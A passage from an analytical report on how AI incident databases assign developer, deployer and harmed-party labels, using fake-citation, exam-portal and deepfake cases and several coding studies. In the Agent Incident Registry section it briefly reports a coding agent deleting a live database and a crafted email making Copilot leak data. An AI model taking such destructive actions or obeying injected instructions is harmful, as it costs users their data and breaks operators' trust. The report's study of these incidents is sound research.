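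COEMPT's chief, whom Oneindia identifies as Raju, disputes part of the story, saying that the server the hacker reached was for testing, held dummy examination data and had no connection to clients' work. This addresses the claim about the server more directly than the one about Gemini, so it is still unclear whether any real student's data went to Google. The editor added a useful warning that the record does not establish that Gemini caused the portal's weaknesses or that anyone altered marks. A warning about who deployed which system would have been just as useful.

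If the allegation is true, the use was deliberate, because someone had to write the call to Gemini into the script, but nobody has alleged an intent to harm students. Whether the use was unapproved depends on whose approval is meant. COEMPT could have told its engineers to use Gemini without the knowledge of the board, its client.

### Westfield High School: deliberate misuse outside school

*Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* (Singer, 2024) reported that girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned in the autumn of 2023 that male classmates had made and shared sexually explicit fake images of them. This is the clearest example of deliberate misuse among the four cases. The tool is less typical, since the record lists the Clothoff deepfake app, which is hardly a general tool like ChatGPT. The students who allegedly used it weren't trusting it too much, and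 they were using it for a purpose its makers had foreseen.

A copy of the record on the AI Incident Database's staging site lists "Developers of Clothoff" as the developer and "Unnamed male students" as the deployer. The school has no label, which seems right even though the guide lists schools among typical deployers, because there is no sign that this school selected, bought or permitted the app.

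The description on the same page makes the school look more involved than it was. It says that the images "were created and shared at Westfield High School" in October 2023, which is when the school found out about them. Several of the news reports attached to the record put the events in the summer, and Richards and colleagues place them outside school, beyond its direct jurisdiction.

The school became involved only after the misuse. The district told reporters that it had immediately opened an investigation, consulted the police and given the year group counselling. Parents wanted more, and according to the record's description, the school's response "reportedly left perpetrators unaccountable". This criticism is about how the school handled the misuse, which the deployer field was not meant to record. Listing the school as a deployer to capture it would mislead readers into thinking the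 school had used or allowed the app.

Richards and colleagues discuss this incident among those in which neither the developer nor the deployer is known. These made up 9.4% of the 962 incidents they studied, and 80% of these unknown cases involved deepfakes. The staging copy's labels are filled in, however, and include "Unnamed male students." The researchers counted placeholders such as "unknown-hacker" as unknown, so they probably treated this label the same way, unless editors added it after the researchers downloaded the data in March 2025.

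That coding suits their purpose, which was to see what happens when no identifiable party can answer publicly for a harm. But someone can be identified without being named publicly. In one report attached to the AI Incident Database's record, a mother recalls the principal telling her that "the person who did it is gone". Another describes an accused student who was back at school after a suspension. School officials apparently thought they knew who was involved, even though the police had recovered no images and struggled to trace where they came from. The students were minors, so there was a good reason not to publish names. Coding such a case as "unknown" makes it indistinguishable from one where nobody has any idea who made the images.

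### The cases side by side

The table adds Crabill for comparison. The second and third columns rest partly on allegations. The fourth column lists who was in a position to check or supervise, but does not establish that they failed in a legal duty.

| Case | Who chose the tool? | Who used it? | Who could have checked or supervised? | Who is in the deployer field? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan & Cromwell | Unclear | Someone who worked on the motion | Reviewers at the firm, under its own policies | The firm, Dietderich, "Law firms", "Lawyers" |
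| Utah brief | Apparently the law clerk | The law clerk | Bednar, who signed; the firm that employed the clerk | No record found |
| COEMPT | Unclear for Gemini; the board for OnMark | COEMPT staff, allegedly, through scripts | COEMPT; the board, as its client | COEMPT, the board, the Government of India |
| Westfield | Male students, allegedly | Male students, allegedly | Unclear; the events took place outside school | "Unnamed male students" |
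| Crabill | Crabill | Crabill | Crabill, who filed; his boss, who received the draft | Crabill |

The deployer field lists users in the Westfield and Crabill incidents. It lists only institutions for COEMPT, and for Sullivan & Cromwell it lists an institution and a senior partner whose role in the incident is uncertain. Each entry is defensible under some reading of "deployer", but a reader who sees the label without the details of the case cannot tell which reading the editor meant.

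The field is also a flat list, so it can't show that one person was more involved than another. Courts have drawn such distinctions in similar cases. In a lawsuit against Walmart, three lawyers signed a motion that cited invented cases. The judge fined the lawyer who had added the cases $3,000 and removed him from the lawsuit, and fined the other two $1,000 each, according to the ABA Journal's *No. 42 law firm by head count sanctioned over fake case citations*. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reported that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third was local counsel who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. If an editor entered all three lawyers from either case as deployers, they would look equally involved.

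### The editors' rules and the case for them

Most of these labels follow from instructions in the guide. For legal errors, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to tag the "responsible firm or lawyer" as a deployer "only to the extent supported by the public record". That limit is clear enough, but the word "responsible" brings back the ambiguity they removed from the definition. They also allow tagging a lawyer who signs and files a defective AI-assisted brief, if the lawyer is central to the event. Bednar would easily meet that condition, though he barely fits the definition. The guide therefore has two standards for the person who signs, one based on what they did with the system and one on their importance to the story. The tag on Dietderich makes more sense under the second.

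The Sullivan & Cromwell record lists "Generative AI developers" because editors may not guess the developer's name, even from a law firm's list of clients. If the type of technology is clear but the supplier is not, they use a general class. Google appears in the COEMPT record because the hacker named Gemini, and OpenAI could appear in a record of the Utah case because the lawyers admitted that the text came from ChatGPT.

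Editors also pair a specific name with a reusable class, such as Sullivan & Cromwell with "Law firms." The class has to describe the part that the named party played. Editors don't do this consistently. The COEMPT record has no class such as "education technology companies" among its deployers, so a search for incidents involving that kind of vendor would miss it.

The most obvious argument for these rules is fairness. The claim against COEMPT's engineers came from one hacker, the record has one news report attached, and the company disputes part of the wider story. Naming individual engineers on that basis could harm people who did nothing wrong. This concern is stronger for schoolchildren, and for a junior clerk whom even the court chose not to name.

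The rules also let readers check the labels, since they can open the attached reports and see why a party is listed. If editors could infer supervision failures, they might assume that any firm with fake citations in a filing had neglected to train its staff. That guess could easily have been wrong about Sullivan & Cromwell, which says it had training requirements. The general classes also help people search the database when they don't already know the names. A law firm that wants to learn from other firms' mistakes can start from "Law firms" and find cases even where the press never found out which chatbot was involved.

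### Facts about policy, training and supervision

The objection to the rules is that they depend on the quality of public reporting. News stories about AI misuse usually describe a person, a tool and an embarrassing result. They less often explain whether the employer had a policy, who was supposed to review the work, or whether anyone had taught the employee that chatbots invent things. An editor who sticks to the evidence will leave these facts out, so the record will tend to focus on whoever the story was about.

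The cases give the objection some support. The details about the Utah firm came out because judges demanded an explanation, and Sullivan & Cromwell described its policies in a letter to a court. An accounting firm or a hospital that made the same mistake in an internal report would not have to explain it to a judge. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that the database probably underrepresents harms inside private organisations. But these are a handful of cases that attracted attention, so they can't show how often such facts are missing.

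Even the facts that become public may be one-sided. In a court filing about one of its lawyers' use of AI, the law firm Buchalter wrote that it had measures to block certain unauthorised tools and would continue to educate its lawyers and staff. That may be true, but a firm facing sanctions has an incentive to present the problem as one person breaking good rules. The guide makes a similar point about primary sources, in which an institution may reliably report what it did but present its responsibility in a favourable light. An editor who repeats a firm's account of its own policies should attribute it to the firm.

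The objection also doesn't usually apply to people who represent themselves in court. They normally choose the tool, use it and sign the result, so no employer or supervisor is missing from the deployer field. Mukunda cites a separate database of AI hallucination cases that grew from around 90 entries to 1,333 in about a year, and notes that many of these cases come from small practices and from people representing themselves.

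For incidents inside institutions, though, the objection seems right, and abandoning the evidence rule wouldn't fix the problem. Editors can't record a training programme that no source mentions, but they can avoid presenting a gap in the evidence as a finding. At present, when the deployer field doesn't name the institution, the omission can mean that the institution had no part in the use, as at Westfield, or that nobody has reported what part it had, as with Baker Law Group.

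An incident record can show whether the employer allowed the tool. The Sullivan & Cromwell description mentions the breach of policy in a single clause, and the optional editor's note could include a sentence such as "Sources do not report whether the employer allowed the tool." Researchers who download only the role fields would still miss this information, so they would need to read the descriptions before concluding that an individual deployer acted alone.

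## Who is recorded as harmed?

Editors can list only someone who did something as a developer or deployer, but they can list a person, a company, a court or even an abstract interest such as privacy as a harmed party. Two editors can therefore describe the same kind of injury in very different words, and later counts of victims will differ as a result.

### Classes first, names second

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to start with the narrowest class that accurately describes who was harmed, and to add a person's name only if it makes the record materially more useful. If a hiring system screens out women, for example, "Women job applicants" may be the right entry, because "Women" would be too broad and "women applying for engineering roles at one named company" would be needlessly narrow.

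If a local news story names an elderly person who lost money to a scam, the editor should write "elderly scam victims" instead of the name. A politician impersonated in a deepfake can appear by name alongside the class "public officials", because the target's identity is part of the event. It may also be appropriate to name people who deliberately speak out, such as plaintiffs and whistleblowers.

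This caution makes sense because someone who appears once in a local paper may not want a permanent entry in an international database, and the name would rarely help anyone prevent the next scam. However, classes are always plural, so "elderly scam victims" could mean one person or a thousand. Counting harmed-party entries therefore shows how many incidents a label appears in, but not how many people were harmed.

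The second version of the guide also expanded the vocabulary for interests that an incident can harm. Its four preferred terms are privacy, environmental quality, epistemic integrity and information integrity. Epistemic integrity is the ability of a particular audience, institution or process to find out what is true, so a fake video that misleads voters could damage it. Information integrity is the reliability of a particular body of information, such as a record system. Editors are not supposed to add this term every time misinformation appears.

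At least two older records in the AI Incident Database list "privacy" as a harmed party. Incident 513 concerns an Italian regulator's reported ban on ChatGPT, and Incident 636 concerns AI romance apps that reportedly harvested users' data.

Listing a harmed interest, such as "Privacy", is useful when nobody can identify the victims. If a fake video circulates among an unknown audience, editors would otherwise have to leave the field empty or enter something vague like "General public". But Atherton and McGregor also want editors to list the affected people whenever they can, so one leak of chat logs could produce two entries, "chatbot users" and "Privacy", for the same injury. The new interest terms help people search for a type of harm, but someone counting victims should leave them out.

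### Three cases of false citations

Incidents 541 and 615 are the records of the Mata and Crabill cases. A third record in the AI Incident Database, *Incident 709*, concerns a litigant in a civil case in Manchester, England, who had no lawyer and asked ChatGPT for help. The chatbot invented one case and made up passages from three real ones, and the litigant presented all four to the court. The judge looked into it, decided that the litigant had not meant to mislead anyone, and imposed no penalty.

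| Record | Deployer | Harmed parties listed | Who else may have borne a cost? | What happened to the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident 541 (Mata) | Schwartz and LoDuca | Schwartz, LoDuca, Roberto Mata | The court; Avianca | A $5,000 penalty, shared with their firm |
| Incident 615 (Crabill) | Crabill | Crabill, his client, "Legal system" | The court that handled the motion | Lost his job; suspended for a year and a day |
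| Incident 709 (Manchester) | "Unnamed Manchester litigant" | "Unnamed Manchester litigant", "Manchester court system", "General public" | The opposing party, which had a lawyer | No penalty |

In each of the three incidents, a court had to deal with authorities that did not exist. A researcher counting incidents that harmed a court would find none by searching for the guide's standard class, "Courts", and only the Manchester case by searching for any label containing the word "court". Including "Legal system" brings the total to two. The researcher would have to read about Mata to count it, although it is the best documented of the three, since Judge Castel's opinion describes how fake opinions waste courts' time.

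The opposing parties are missing from the Mata and Manchester records altogether, though Avianca's lawyers had to spend time looking for the fake cases.

The current rules would only partly improve on this. For false citations, Atherton and McGregor suggest courts, clients, parties to proceedings, judicial integrity or the legal system as possible harmed parties when the evidence supports them. They don't rank these options, so two careful editors could still choose different ones. "Judicial integrity" is also missing from the guide's list of preferred terms.

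The guide recommends the label "parties to legal proceedings" for burdened litigants. This label would count Avianca among those harmed, but it would also put Avianca and Mata in the same class, although they were on opposite sides and lost different things. In the Manchester case, the class would include the person who presented the false citations.

"General public" is the hardest of these labels to defend. The Manchester record has one report attached, and its description includes no effect outside the courtroom. If the label is justified because everyone has an interest in courts that rely on real law, it applies to every false citation and can't distinguish one case from another. "Manchester court system" is closer to the narrowest accurate class, though "Courts" would be easier to find.

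### When the deployer is also a victim

All three records list the user as both deployer and harmed party. In each, the generated sentence also puts the user first among those harmed, ahead of the client or the court.

There is a good argument that the double label is accurate, because a product can mislead the person who uses it, and that person can then fail somebody else. Schwartz believed he was using a search engine. The guide's definition of harm covers financial loss, psychological harm and damage to reputation, and it has no exception for people who were partly to blame. Li and colleagues counted both Crabill and his client as harmed. The harm occurred only because the chatbot invented material and the lawyer failed to check it.

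Leaving users out would also hide a product risk. A lawyer in British Columbia who cited invented cases in a divorce said she had not known that ChatGPT could make things up. A company trying to improve its warnings would want to find people like her.

The objection is that a sanction for misconduct differs in kind from a client's loss. Mata had done nothing wrong when his lawyers, Schwartz and LoDuca, put his case at risk, whereas they were penalized for acting in bad faith. Calling that penalty a harm caused by AI has the odd implication that a stricter judge would create more victims, and it treats the court's attempt to hold the lawyers accountable as part of the damage.

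The guide's categories support this objection. Atherton and McGregor define an incident response as a concrete action that someone takes because of the event. They list fines, sanctions and disciplinary action as "accountability" responses, and put refunds and compensation under a separate type, "redress". By these definitions, the lawyers' penalty and Crabill's suspension are responses to the incidents, and arguably so is the loss of Crabill's job.

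Leaving those consequences aside, the three users' claims to be victims look quite different. The Manchester litigant has the best claim to have been misled, since a judge accepted that the mistake was innocent, but the record describes no loss to the litigant. Crabill lost far more, mostly through decisions by his employer and a judge. Schwartz and LoDuca are left with embarrassment and bad publicity, and LoDuca's claim is weaker because he did not use the chatbot.

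The objection seems right about penalties, but it does not justify removing every user from the harmed-party field. Someone who loses money or their reputation by trusting a false answer has been harmed, even if they should have checked it. Editors could keep the harmed-party label where a source describes such a loss and record the penalty as a response.

That would require using the response feature more consistently. The AI Incident Database marks Incident 541 as "Responded", but its timeline puts the word "Response" on a story about a lawyer asking the judge to spare sanctions, not on the stories about the fine. Incident 615 has no such mark, even though one of its four reports is about Crabill's suspension.

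### Harm to people who never used the system

False citations are unusual in how often they also harm the user. For generative AI as a whole, the best evidence on who is harmed comes from a published study by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. The researchers, all at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC Repository and kept the 499 incidents in which they judged a generative system to be at fault. They excluded the OECD's monitor because it collects incidents automatically and defines them more broadly.

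Two of the researchers coded the incidents by hand. They trained together on a random tenth, coded the rest independently, and met regularly to settle every disagreement. For each incident, they recorded up to two affected groups, up to two harms, and as many failures as applied.

They sorted the affected groups into seven categories, according to whether the people or organisations had directly and intentionally interacted with the system:

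| Interacted with the system | Did not interact with it |
|---|---|
| Individual end users, acting in their own interests | Individuals beyond the end user, such as the subject of a deepfake |
| Organisational end users, including people acting on an organisation's behalf | Organisations beyond the end user, such as a magazine that unknowingly receives machine-written stories |
| Developers and deployers | Communities, such as visual artists |
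| | Society |

Most incidents harmed people or groups in the right-hand column. Li and colleagues chart the size of each category but don't give exact figures. The largest category is individuals other than the end user, followed by society and then individual end users. Developers and deployers come last.

The most common type of harm was harm to autonomy, which includes impersonation and the loss of copyright or control over one's likeness. It occurred in 178 incidents, and in all but one the victims were individuals or organisations that had not used the system. Political and economic harm occurred in 106 incidents and affected society in all but one. Damage to reputation was the only type that tended to affect those who had interacted with the system.

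This result depends heavily on cases of deliberate misuse. Li and colleagues found malicious use in 198 incidents, about 40% of the total, and much of it involved deepfakes. Only 23 incidents involved "improper use", the category for professional work that someone failed to review. Hallucination appeared in 56 and was the failure most often associated with harm to people who had interacted with the system. The result is therefore a poor guide to cases where an employee trusts a chatbot too much, since both the user and an outsider may be harmed.

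An incident that harmed both users and non-users counts in both categories, so "most incidents harmed non-users" does not mean that most incidents left users unharmed. The limit of two harmed groups per incident also excludes some victims. For example, the researchers' two entries for the Crabill case omit the legal system, which the AI Incident Database lists.

Some of the recorded harm is also hypothetical, because the coders assumed the worst case when they could not establish from the sources whether anyone had been hurt. For instance, after a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, the coders treated the decision as though it had been wrong.

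An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues (2024) found almost the opposite. They used language models to classify 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, and the vast majority harmed the person interacting with the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, and point to a study of speech generators in which most victims were also not interacting with the system. That is plausible, because the person shown in a deepfake has no part in making it. But Li and colleagues coded their incidents by hand, so some of the difference could come from the methods.

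News coverage also affects the result. Li and colleagues warn that deepfakes may be overreported because they are sensational and easy to understand, while people may hide unapproved use of AI at work or in universities. Slow harms to users, such as addiction or a decline in critical thinking, rarely produce a single event that a database can record. Better coverage of hidden use or slow harms could raise the users' share, though it is hard to say by how much.

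### Why it matters for remedies

A contract remedy normally helps only the people who made the contract. A user, or the user's employer, may have an agreement with the chatbot's supplier. Mata had an agreement with his lawyers, but Avianca had none with those lawyers or with OpenAI. The subject of a deepfake usually has no agreement with anyone involved and may never learn which tool made the image. Complaints systems for account holders and warnings shown only on the user's screen also don't reach people harmed by someone else's use of a tool.

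Li and colleagues argue that non-users often have to rely on slow, indirect routes, such as the lawsuits that authors and publishers have brought over training data. They see this as a breakdown in accountability, because people who choose to use the technology benefit while others bear most of the risk. Developers then have little reason to study harm to outsiders unless an external body rewards or requires it.

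Their first recommendation, basic AI literacy for the public, would help some outsiders indirectly. For example, a lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases is less likely to harm a client by citing one. But AI literacy would not stop someone who wants to make a fake nude image of a classmate.

Remedies of any kind seem uncommon. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* found few legal actions or corrective measures in the privacy and ethics incidents it covers, although private settlements might not appear in public sources. Courts are an exception because a judge can order a remedy for people who never used the tool, as the Utah court did for the client and the opposing side.

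Most institutions have no such power. Incident 490 in the AI Incident Database concerns the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which reportedly closed to submissions after a flood of apparently machine-written stories. The database lists the deployer as "Clarkesworld story submitters", a group from whom the magazine could hardly recover its costs. The closure also shut out writers who had not used AI. They had no contract to enforce and no product to complain about.

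## How much do role labels change the statistics?

In an invented example, a database has 100 records of people misusing general tools at work. The deployer field names only the employee in 60 of them, only the employer in 25, and both in 15. An analyst would find that 40% of the records name an institution.

The editors then adopt a new rule and tag the employer whenever the use was part of the person's job. Of the 60 records that named only an employee, 20 concern private use and stay as they are. The other 40 gain an employer tag, so 80 of the 100 records now name an institution. That is twice as many as before, although the events and what is known about the employers have not changed.

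| Invented figures | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Employee only | 60 | 20 |
| Employer only | 25 | 25 |
| Both | 15 | 55 |
| Records that name an institution | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Employers among all deployer entries | 40 of 115 (35%) | 80 of 155 (52%) |

The size of the increase also depends on what the analyst counts. Employers' share of all deployer entries rises much less than the share of records that name an employer. In a study of individual misuse, the count would not change, because 75 records name an employee under either rule.

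Nobody appears to have tested this on a real deployer field, so the size of the effect in practice is unclear. Indirect evidence comes from studies that count existing labels and from one registry whose makers tested the effect of reassigning disputed labels.

### Developers and deployers in 962 incidents

Richards and colleagues largely used the developer and deployer fields as editors had filled them in for their 962 incidents. They sorted the incidents by whether each party was known and whether the developer and deployer were the same.

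The developer and deployer were the same in almost 45% of incidents. Both were known in 71.5%, so they were different parties in about 27%. Neither was known in 9.4%, which leaves about 19% in which only one was known.

The 45% figure depends partly on who counts as a deployer. It includes 41 Tesla crashes, in which Tesla was both developer and deployer under the older definition. Under the October 2026 wording, a driver who switches on Autopilot has intentionally used the system, so an editor could list the driver as a deployer. If drivers replaced Tesla in the deployer field, the share would fall to about 41%. If editors listed both, the share would depend on how the analyst treated records that list Tesla in both fields and the driver only as a deployer, and the paper gives no rule for such records.

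The researchers made their own categories for harmed parties because the database's entries follow no fixed list. They found harm to the public in 39% of incidents, to users in 35% and to vulnerable individuals in 34%. The categories overlap, so one incident can count in all three.

The order of the three could easily change with the definition of "public". The label covers people harmed during ordinary activities they can't opt out of, such as walking down the street or visiting a hospital, but it also includes scam victims. The paper describes 44 scams among the incidents with no known developer or deployer. Moving the victims in those cases alone to a separate category could lower the public's share to about 34%, just behind users.

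### Which incidents drew a response?

Richards and colleagues also looked at the 48 incidents in which editors had tagged at least one report as a "response". They conclude that an identifiable responsible party does not necessarily lead to more accountability. Incidents with the same developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% of these 48 (about 16 incidents, compared with about 22 for a proportional share). Incidents in which both were unknown made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the 48 (about 14 incidents, compared with about 5).

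This comparison depends heavily on which reports editors tagged as responses. The database defined a response as an official public statement from an entity allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. An anonymous scammer is unlikely to issue one. The researchers read the tagged reports and found that, when an incident had no known developer or deployer, the reports recorded the reactions of other people, such as victims and legislators. The Westfield deepfake case alone had 21 tagged reports. Overall, 97% of the tagged reports did not meet the database's definition.

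If only official responses counted, incidents with no known developer or deployer would have almost none, and the comparison would reverse. The original figures still show that anonymous deepfakes provoked public demands for action, which is how Richards and colleagues mostly interpret them. But the figures are weak evidence that known companies escape accountability more often than unknown culprits.

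Timing may also have contributed. Editors started tagging responses in 2023, and Booth (2026) reported in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents linked to deepfake video have since outnumbered those involving autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Many of the anonymous cases therefore probably happened while editors were looking for responses.

The paper's counts of responses are inconsistent. It gives 163 tagged reports, but describes the official responses first as 5 out of "the 64 reports" and later as 5 out of 163. The 97% failure rate matches the total of 163, since 5 out of 64 would give 92%. The paper also gives a figure of 638 reports, which probably covers everything attached to the 48 incidents. Official responses are rare on any of these counts.

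Another finding depends on the meaning of "deployer". Richards and colleagues found no responses in cases where a third party had deployed a large technology company's language model, yet their appendix lists Mata v. Avianca among the incidents with a response. Their discussion section narrows the claim to responses from the large companies, which resolves most of the conflict. But a reader still has to decide whether a lawyer using ChatGPT is a deployer in the same sense as a business that builds a product on OpenAI's model.

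### How many developers are unknown?

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, OpenAI was the developer most often associated with incidents (14%), followed by Meta (10%). The developer was unknown in almost half of all reported incidents.

The page has no date. On a companion page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative says 426 incidents make up 35% of the dataset, which implies a total of about 1,200, some of them from 2025. The developer figures therefore probably date from the second half of 2025. The tracker's current front page gives no developer shares.

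OpenAI's 14% is a share of only those incidents whose developer was among the ten most frequently reported. If all ten were named companies, the eight below Meta would have to average 9.5% each, almost level with Meta's 10%. It seems more likely that "unknown" was one of the ten. If so, leaving it out would raise OpenAI's share to more than a quarter without changing any record.

"Almost half" is also hard to reconcile with the count by Richards and colleagues. Both parties were known in 71.5% of their incidents, so the developer was unknown in at most 28.5%. Even if the developer was unknown in all of the roughly 250 incidents added by the time of MIT's count, the share would have reached only about 43%. Booth puts the share at more than a third of incidents since 2023.

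The most likely explanation is that the analysts meant different things by "unknown". For instance, the Sullivan & Cromwell record lists the developer as "Generative AI developers". One analyst could count that developer as known because the field has an entry, while another could count it as unknown because the entry doesn't identify anyone. Neither would be wrong, but their totals would not be comparable.

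Meta's 10% may also include incidents in which it carried the material but someone else built the tool that generated it. Atherton told Booth that Meta gets implicated when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, while the tools that scammers used go unreported. Under the current editors' guide, a platform that only carried a campaign belongs among the implicated systems, so revising old records to match could lower Meta's count.

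### Merged names and empty fields

Editors can also change these figures without adding an incident. Atherton and McGregor describe a tool for merging two names for the same party. The editor chooses which name to keep, and the site replaces the other throughout the database. The ordinary interface has no way to undo a merge.

Suppose a record lists "Acme" as the developer and "Acme Inc." as the deployer. A program that compares names will count them as two parties. Merging the names therefore raises the share of incidents with the same developer and deployer. It can also move a company up a ranking by combining incidents that had been split between two spellings. Richards and colleagues' list of large technology companies also needs this kind of check, because it contains 16 names but only about 12 companies, with Alphabet, Google and YouTube all listed separately.

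Other entries are plainly in the wrong place. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page lists ChatGPT as a developer in one incident besides Crabill's and as a deployer in two more, including one where a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a car for $1. The database's *GPT-4* page also lists that model as a deployer. Incident 287 lists "none" as a deployer, which a simple count would treat as a party.

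Correct entries can also inflate totals. Incident 1535, about a suicide that followed conversations with ChatGPT, appears under OpenAI, "Chatbot developers" and "Large language model developers". Adding up developer entries would apparently count one company three times.

The rule against "Unknown" labels could change the statistics the most. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to replace such a label with a role or class that the sources support, or to leave the name out. For audits of old records, they put generic "Unknown", "None" and "Unspecified" entries first. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database still had an entry for "Unknown deployer of MJ Rathbun", meaning whoever ran the AI agent MJ Rathbun.

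The rule makes sense for searching, because "Unknown" isn't an actor and gives readers no information about what the person did. It also stops "Unknown" from topping a list of developers. But an empty field could mean either that the editor searched for a name and found none, or that the editor never filled the field in.

The number of "Unknown" labels will fall as editors clean up old records, so a drop does not by itself show that companies have become more open about their systems. Atherton and McGregor warn that merges and name changes can alter totals when nothing has happened in the outside world, and advise researchers to record the date they downloaded the data.

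### Disputed labels in the Agent Incident Registry

The clearest test of disputed labels comes from *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues 487 events involving AI agents that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Every record needed a source they could open and a supporting word-for-word quotation. Their employer sells agent-security products, which they disclose as a conflict of interest relevant to both collection and coding.

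The registry's role labels describe the part the AI played and do not identify who built or ran it. The registry also separates harm that a real party suffered from a demonstration that harm was possible. It counted the reported deletion of a live database by a coding agent on the Replit platform in July 2025 as harm. Researchers also showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, which the registry counted as a demonstration because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

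| Role of the AI | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 380 | 124 (33%) |
| The AI was the target | 69 | 29 (42%) |
| A person acted on the AI's output | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| Someone only drew out a response | 2 | 0 |
| All records | 487 | 184 (38%) |

Security researchers report many weaknesses in agents before anyone exploits them, and each report adds a record with no harm to the first two rows. A person's misplaced trust in a chatbot probably becomes public mostly after something has gone wrong. The 86% therefore doesn't show that people who rely on AI output cause harm more often than agents do.

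Kumar and colleagues marked the role label as debatable in 113 records, almost a quarter of the total. Leaving out all the debatable records lowered the harm rate for agents that acted from 33% to 32% (100 of 315), so those records made little difference on average.

The researchers then calculated the lowest and highest possible shares of "agent acted" records with actual harm. By subtraction, 65 of the disputed records were in this group, 24 of them with actual harm, and the other 48 were in other groups. Moving the disputed harmful cases out of the group and the disputed harmless ones in gave the lowest share, 27%. Doing the opposite gave the highest, 42%.

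The 27–42% range is a worst case, because it assumes that every doubtful label is wrong in the same direction. Real mistakes would partly cancel out. Still, the range gives an estimate of how far a headline number could move if the coders had judged the difficult cases differently, which neither the MIT tracker nor Richards and colleagues provide.

The range only covers labels that the coders considered doubtful. One curator made or settled all the initial labels, and a second person then checked every record with those labels visible. Reviewers tend to accept an existing answer more often than they would have chosen it themselves, so this check can catch careless errors but can't show whether two people would agree independently. Kumar and colleagues therefore report no agreement rate.

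### Would two editors choose the same label?

No one seems to have published an agreement rate for developer or deployer labels in any AI incident scheme. But researchers have measured agreement on other labels, and their results give some idea of what to expect.

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children and compared two people's independent labels on 150 of them. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) compared two annotators' labels for responses to incidents in 300 records. For *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), two researchers judged which work tasks were exposed to AI in a sample of 100 incidents. The table also includes two scores from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's ten-incident pilot.

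| Study | What two people judged | Agreement (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| *The Quiet Path* | Work tasks exposed to AI | 0.89 |
| *When AI Fails, What's Next?* | Whether courts or police intervened | 0.91 |
| *When AI Fails, What's Next?* | Whether anyone introduced conflict-of-interest protections | 0.17 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Category of harm | 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Main way in which the system failed | 0.67 |
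| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Risk level under the EU AI Act | 0.56 |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Severity of harm | 0.31 |

The studies used different measures, so small gaps between their figures mean little. Coders seem to agree most when they record a visible fact, such as whether a court intervened, and less when they have to judge severity or cause. Naming the developer of a disclosed product is mostly a matter of recording a fact, while deciding whether an employer "authorised" an employee's use of a chatbot is closer to a judgement.

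Jiao and colleagues' coders had particular trouble separating improper use from malicious use, a result that is especially relevant to misuse at work. Jiao and colleagues treat all their findings about failures as provisional, because an agreement score between 0.67 and 0.80 conventionally supports only tentative conclusions.

A simple percentage would be misleading, as the two rows from *When AI Fails, What's Next?* show. In both rows, the annotators agreed on 97% of the records. They agreed on 50 positive cases of court and police interventions and differed on 8, but they agreed on only one positive case of conflict-of-interest protections and differed on 9. Nearly all their agreement on those protections came from the 290 records where neither saw any. Two editors could likewise agree on almost every record in a database but disagree on most of the few where an institution might be a deployer.

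Perfect agreement isn't a realistic goal. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes ambiguity created by a database's own definitions from uncertainty about the facts. Deployer labels have both problems. Editors could define whether an employer's silence counts as authorisation, but a definition wouldn't establish whether Baker Law Group had allowed Crabill to use ChatGPT.

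Paeth and colleagues also report that annotators varied less after CSET refined the definitions and examples in its second taxonomy. Some variation remained, partly because people brought their own cultural and personal experience to the task. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, two annotators independently classify each incident under that taxonomy. The data needed to calculate an agreement rate should therefore exist, but neither source gives one.

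Paeth and colleagues discuss another taxonomy, for the causes of technical failures, that deals with factual uncertainty more directly. Annotators mark each entry as "known" or "potential", save the supporting passage and explain their reasoning. If the deployer field worked this way, an analyst could count institutions with and without the doubtful cases, much as Kumar and colleagues did for agents.

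### Press coverage and missing usage figures

Even if the labels were perfectly consistent, these counts would not measure risk, because press coverage determines which events get into a database. According to Booth, reported incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Atherton attributes part of the rise to closer media attention. The counts also depend on who submits reports. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, and noted that a small team of database editors had submitted many of the reports.

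In the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues recorded how each event became public. Actual harm occurred in 89% of the records that came from real attacks or from failures without an attacker (179 of 202), but in only 2% of those that came from researchers' demonstrations or vulnerability reports (5 of 285). The overall share of records with actual harm therefore depends mainly on the mix of sources.

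Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved actual harm. Leaving out the website that supplied the most records raised this to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raised it to 40%. These changes are about as large as those from reassigning the disputed role labels, though the two tests used somewhat different sets of records.

The mixture of sources can also create a pattern that looks like a finding about the technology, such as a link between autonomy and harm. In the same group of generative agents, harm occurred in 8% of records about simple assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems, but many more of the records about assistants came from researchers' reports. When Kumar and colleagues used the full registry and gave each level of autonomy the same mixture of sources, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems.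 Some of the groups were too small for precise estimates, so this doesn't prove that autonomy makes no difference.

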